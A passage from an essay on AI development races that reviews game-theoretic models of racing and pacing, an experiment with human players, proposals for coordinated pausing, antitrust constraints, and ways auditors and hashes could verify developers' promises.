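*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a theoretical model in which a race can become more dangerous when the teams know each other's capabilities. In the model, safety work makes a disaster less likely but also makes a team less likely to finish first.

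A two-team version shows why knowledge can make a disaster more likely. Each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and each team picks a level of safety *s*, also between 0 and 1. The team with the higher capability minus *s* builds the AI, which causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Each team cares only about winning without a disaster.

If neither team knows either capability, both choose a safety level of 0.5. Adding 0.01 to that would make a win 0.01 safer and 0.01 less likely, and the two effects cancel because a team's chance of winning and the chance that its win is safe are both one half. The risk of disaster is therefore 50%. If both capabilities are public, the team behind can cut its safety to zero, so the leader stays ahead only if its safety level is no higher than its lead. The average lead is one third, which makes the average risk 67%.

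Openness lowers the risk when the leader is far ahead. With a lead of 0.8, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8 and the risk falls to 20%, but with a lead of 0.1 the risk rises to 90%. In this version openness helps only if the lead exceeds 0.5, which happens a quarter of the time. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager later studied a more general model and also found that openness lowers the risk when rivals turn out to be far apart and raises it when they turn out to be close.

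Amodei estimates that the leading US developers are at most a few months apart, and publishing capabilities looks most dangerous in a race that close. OpenAI took that risk when it published its perplexity scores. But if Coxon is right that developers exaggerate how threatening their rivals are, accurate information could calm them. A leader that wrongly believes its lead is 0.1 would choose much more safety if it learned that the lead was 0.6.

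### Knowing whether a rival has kept its word

The teams in that model choose once, so none of them can respond to what another does. Real developers choose their speed again and again. Suppose two firms decide every month whether to pace or race, with these monthly payoffs for the firm in the left-hand column:

| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm paces** | 3 | 0 |
| **Firm races** | 5 | 1 |

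In any single month, a firm gets a higher payoff from racing, whatever its rival does, but both do better if both pace than if both race. Suppose each promises to pace until it discovers that the other has raced, and then to race forever. The discount factor *δ* is how much a payoff next month counts compared with the same payoff now. It is below 1 if the firm is impatient or thinks the race may be over by next month.

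If a firm cheats and its rival takes *k* months to find out, the cheat earns 5 a month for *k* months and 1 a month from then on. Averaged over time with the discount factor, that is worth 5 − 4*δ*ᵏ a month, compared with 3 for pacing. Pacing therefore holds if

*δ*ᵏ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

| Months until discovery (*k*) | Lowest *δ* at which pacing holds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.84 |

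Slow detection thus makes pacing harder to sustain. A firm with a monthly discount factor of 0.8, perhaps because it sees a 20% chance each month that the race will end, will keep pacing if its rival would discover cheating within three months (0.8³ is 0.51) but not if discovery takes four (0.41). Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports every three to six months, so an agreement that rivals could check only through such reports would barely hold at best. Developers need to check on each other faster if they expect the race to be decided sooner.

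The checks also have to be accurate. Suppose two firms agree to race forever once a monitor reports cheating. If the monitor wrongly reports cheating in 5% of months, they will start racing after 20 months on average, even if neither cheats. They could agree to race for only a few months after each report, but a milder penalty makes cheating more tempting.

Announcing an intention does little in a single month, because even a firm that plans to race would like its rival to believe it will pace. Announcements become more useful over many months, because permanent racing and permanent pacing can both be stable, and each firm needs to know which one the other expects. A developer could help most by saying how it would respond to a breach, including how soon it would speed up and what would persuade it to slow down again.

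### When profit-seeking firms would pace

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government making them. It came out 12 days after Amodei's first essay on pacing.

Each firm in the model chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) at every moment, and can see how capable the other is. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or society's preparedness, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. While the more capable firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and this risk never falls as that firm moves further above the threshold. Before any disaster, a firm's profit grows with its own capability at a rate *α* and shrinks with its rival's capability at a smaller rate *β*.

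The result depends on the effective hazard. This is the constant rate of disaster that would make racing from the safety threshold worth exactly as much as it is worth under the real, changing risk. Fudenberg and Koh look for equilibria, meaning pairs of strategies that neither firm can improve on by changing its own, and mostly consider strategies that depend only on the current positions:

| Effective hazard | Equilibria |
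|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
| Between the two cutoffs | Racing and pacing are both possible |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Pacing, but not constant racing |

The lower cutoff is the extra profit growth two firms get by both racing instead of both pacing. If the danger is below that, both would rather race. The upper cutoff is the growth a firm gives up by pacing while its rival's path stays the same. If the danger is above that, a leading firm gains by slowing for a while, even against a rival that always races.

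Between the cutoffs, both firms prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about by slowing down alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows for a time against a rival that always races earns 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 from racing immediately. This resembles the unilateral-slowing argument, except that the loss is to the firm's profits. With the same danger and payoffs, the two firms could also have paced together. The outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do, so a credible statement of intentions could change it.

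Faster progress in safety favours pacing. Suppose *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and the hazard is a constant 0.3 whenever capability is above the threshold:

| Speed of safety progress (*g*) | Lower cutoff | Upper cutoff | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Racing |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | Either |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Pacing |

When safety advances almost as fast as capability can, a firm gives up little growth by keeping to the threshold. A firm also has more reason to pace itself when the danger is greater, or when it is patient and the danger grows as a race goes on. But a leader already far above the threshold will keep racing, because it would have to wait too long for safety to catch up. Developers who put off pacing may therefore find that it is no longer worthwhile.

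Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm can hide its internal models for a fixed time before releasing them. A firm can now race in secret and build a lasting lead before its rival notices. Their formula gives the following results for *α* = 2, *β* = 1, *g* = 0.5, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard:

| Hazard | Longest delay at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | None; pacing fails however short the delay |
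| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 or more | Any delay |

The units are arbitrary, but the firms can tolerate a delay about seven times as long at a hazard of 0.9 as at 0.6. Openness matters most when the danger is moderate, because no amount of it produces pacing when the danger is low, and fear of disaster is enough on its own when the danger is high. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance through embedded evaluators.

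The apparent contradiction with Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, who also model revealing capability, comes from the choices each model allows. A firm in the newer model can respond to what it sees, so openness exposes cheating, whereas a team in the older model can only decide how much safety to sacrifice. Real developers are probably closer to the newer model while many rounds of competition lie ahead. If one of them came within weeks of a decisive lead, the older model would describe them better, and publishing everyone's position could do harm.

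### An experiment with people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a race for money. They recruited 471 participants online and analysed data from 338, who made 2,888 choices after the first round.

Each participant played a company competing against one other company. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won a prize worth £2, and tied players split it. A winner who had always chosen Unsafe faced a 10%, 60% or 90% risk, depending on the group, of a setback that wiped out all their earnings from the race. A winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time faced half that risk.

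Both predictions the researchers registered in advance failed. Players chose Unsafe 56% of the time whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, and people who took bigger gambles in a separate task were no more likely to choose Unsafe. The researchers later added a group with a maximum risk of 10%, which chose Unsafe 64% of the time. This group differed from each of the others by about a third of a standard deviation, which is fairly small.

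The finding in the paper's title comes from exploratory analysis and is weaker than the title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 34% higher for each step the player was behind. This result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in a very similar one (p = 0.113). After a round in which the player had chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, the estimated odds were instead about 16% lower for each step behind.

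The evidence that players copied each other is better. Players who had just chosen Safe had about 1.8 times the odds of switching to Unsafe if their rival had just chosen Unsafe. In a second analysis, which allows for lasting differences between pairs, the odds were about 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). The researchers caution that none of these associations shows cause and effect.

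The experiment also can't show whether openness helps, because every player could always see the rival's last choice, progress and accumulated risk. To find out, researchers could hide the rival's position from half the pairs and the rival's choices from another group. They would also need a disaster that hurts both players, since a setback in this game hurts only the winner.

### What the games leave out

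Nobody has measured the quantities that decide the outcome in these models. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the firms agree on the rate of disaster, but real developers disagree about it. A developer that thinks the danger is high may want to pace while a less worried rival wants to race, and evidence about the danger might then help more than news about who is ahead. The model's safety threshold also rises at a fixed speed whatever the firms do, but a real developer may be able to make it rise faster by moving staff from capability work to safety.

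If there is a third firm, the frontier can pass the threshold even if the other two pace. The model also treats capability as a single number, while a real developer can be ahead in programming and behind in biology. The threat to race forever after a breach may not be believable, because both firms would gain by ending the race. The people in the experiment played alone for a few pounds, while a company contains founders, investors and engineers who want different things.

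Language models cannot easily stand in for companies in such games. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven models play the same race. They found that a model could recall the rules well and still lose track of the state of the game, and that models that chose Unsafe about equally often could respond quite differently to their rivals.

The theory is still useful for checking whether a developer's beliefs are consistent. Fudenberg and Koh's result implies that two profit-seeking firms wouldn't race constantly if both understood that the danger was very high. So a developer that calls the danger very high but expects its rivals to race anyway must think those rivals underestimate the danger or want something besides profit, and outsiders can ask which.

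### Coordinated pausing

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) sets out the most detailed plan for developers to stop together. Under this plan, a developer tests its frontier models for dangerous capabilities and pauses work on any model that fails. Other developers hear of the failure and pause work on similar models. The developer or an auditor then investigates and adds safeguards, and everyone resumes once the models meet a safety standard. The pause covers development, release, access to similar models already in use, and publication of related research.

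| Version | How rivals learn of a failed test | Who makes sure they pause |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | The developer publishes the result | Nobody, apart from public pressure and whistleblowers |
| Pausing agreement | The developer tells the others, under a contract | The other developers, through contractual penalties |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor tests everyone's models and notifies the rest | The auditor |
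| Legal requirement | A regulator notifies them | The regulator, who can impose fines |

Alaga and Schuett like the voluntary version least and think the law should eventually require pausing. Until then they favour the mutual auditor, because every developer would face the same tests and the auditor could check, at least to some extent, whether developers had paused.

The scheme leaves the hardest definitions open, including how dangerous a result must be to count as a failure and which models are similar enough to pause. Those gaps would matter in a dispute, because developers would have reasons to manipulate the scheme. A leader could trigger a false alarm to hold back rivals, and a developer that had fallen behind could do the same to catch up. A developer might also pay the penalty and carry on. Others could keep improving their methods during the pause and then advance suddenly when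 it ended.

The scheme also reveals capabilities as a side effect. Everyone who receives a notice that some model can now plan a cyberattack learns that such a model can be built. An auditor could leave out the developer's name, but with only four or five developers at the frontier, the others might guess it.

In August 2026, OpenAI found that its Astra model might be Critical in cybersecurity. Such a finding might have led to a coordinated pause, but no known agreement obliged other developers to pause similar models.

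### What competition law allows

Developers often say they fear competition law. In the United States, the main rule is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements automatically, including those to fix prices or limit output. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, applies antitrust law to the four versions of coordinated pausing. Voluntary pausing raises little concern, because a company that acts alone has made no agreement. A pausing agreement is much riskier, since a court may treat it as rivals agreeing to limit output. A mutual auditor could create the same problem, because one company's failed test would hold back another company's product, though an independent auditor with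 objective tests would give the developers a better defence. Pausing because the law requires it breaks no antitrust rule. Voluntary pausing is therefore the legally safest version that developers can adopt today, but nobody enforces it.

Alaga and Schuett were more hopeful about separate agreements between each developer and a third party, which they thought would avoid the problem, but they stressed that they weren't antitrust experts. They noted that European law also prohibits agreements that restrict competition.

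Even OpenAI's old promise to stop competing with a careful rival and start assisting it could raise a legal issue. Felstead points out that OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but the rival would presumably have to agree to the assistance, and the two companies might then have an unlawful agreement to limit output.

The law also affects what rivals may tell each other. Felstead thinks that testing each other's models and sharing incident reports are unlikely to raise serious legal concerns. OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models in 2025. Planned release dates, prices and product strategies are riskier to share, because rivals could use them to compete less. But a developer needs to know about a rival's schedule to tell whether that rival is pacing.

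Altman has claimed that work on coordination can begin without an exemption from antitrust law. Felstead's analysis supports him on joint tests, incident reports and common definitions. Each developer can also announce the condition under which it would slow down. The claim is much weaker for a binding agreement to delay training. A developer can therefore reasonably cite antitrust law for not signing a joint pause, but not for failing to say when it would pause by itself.

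Felstead describes several ways to reduce the uncertainty:

- Congress could amend a 1993 law on joint research, which guarantees qualifying projects the rule of reason but excludes limits on output. An exception could cover safety pauses that are transparent, limited in time and open to review.
- Congress could copy a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law.
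- The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could replace the guidelines on collaboration between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024. Private companies could still sue, whatever the guidelines said.
- Developers could ask the Justice Department how it would respond to a specific proposal, under its existing review procedure.

The last option needs no new law. If several developers drafted an agreement to pause and submitted it, the reply would help show whether antitrust law is really stopping them.

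### Checking a promise without learning a secret

Developers can show that they are keeping a promise while revealing little about their capability. Suppose three developers promise not to start a training run above a certain size before March. An auditor could check all three companies' computing records each month and report whether each had complied. Rivals would learn of a breach within about a month (the *k* = 1 case in the detection example) without seeing anyone's schedule, methods or test results. Because the auditor passes on no commercial plans, this should also ease the antitrust problem of sharing information, although the promise itself might still count as an agreement to limit output.

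Alaga and Schuett warn that auditors are unlikely to defend themselves against theft as well as the leading developers. They suggest letting auditors examine a model's weights only in rooms with no connection to outside networks. Cloud companies could also help enforce a pause by cutting off computing power during the pause, if their terms of service allowed it.

They also suggest how to check that a developer hasn't had one model tested and then released a different one. A computer can turn a model's file of weights into a hash, a short code that doesn't reveal the file's contents but changes if anyone alters them. If the tested model and the released model have the same hash, they are the same model. Auditors could also ask both models the same secret questions and compare the answers.

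A developer could use hashes to prove when it had planned to start a training run. It would write a dated memo with the planned start date, add a long string of random characters so that nobody could find the date by trying every possibility, and publish only the memo's hash. If it later announced a delay, it could release the memo, and anyone could check it against the hash. A dishonest developer could publish hashes of several memos with different dates and reveal only the convenient one, so developers should also give each memo to an evaluator when they publish its hash.
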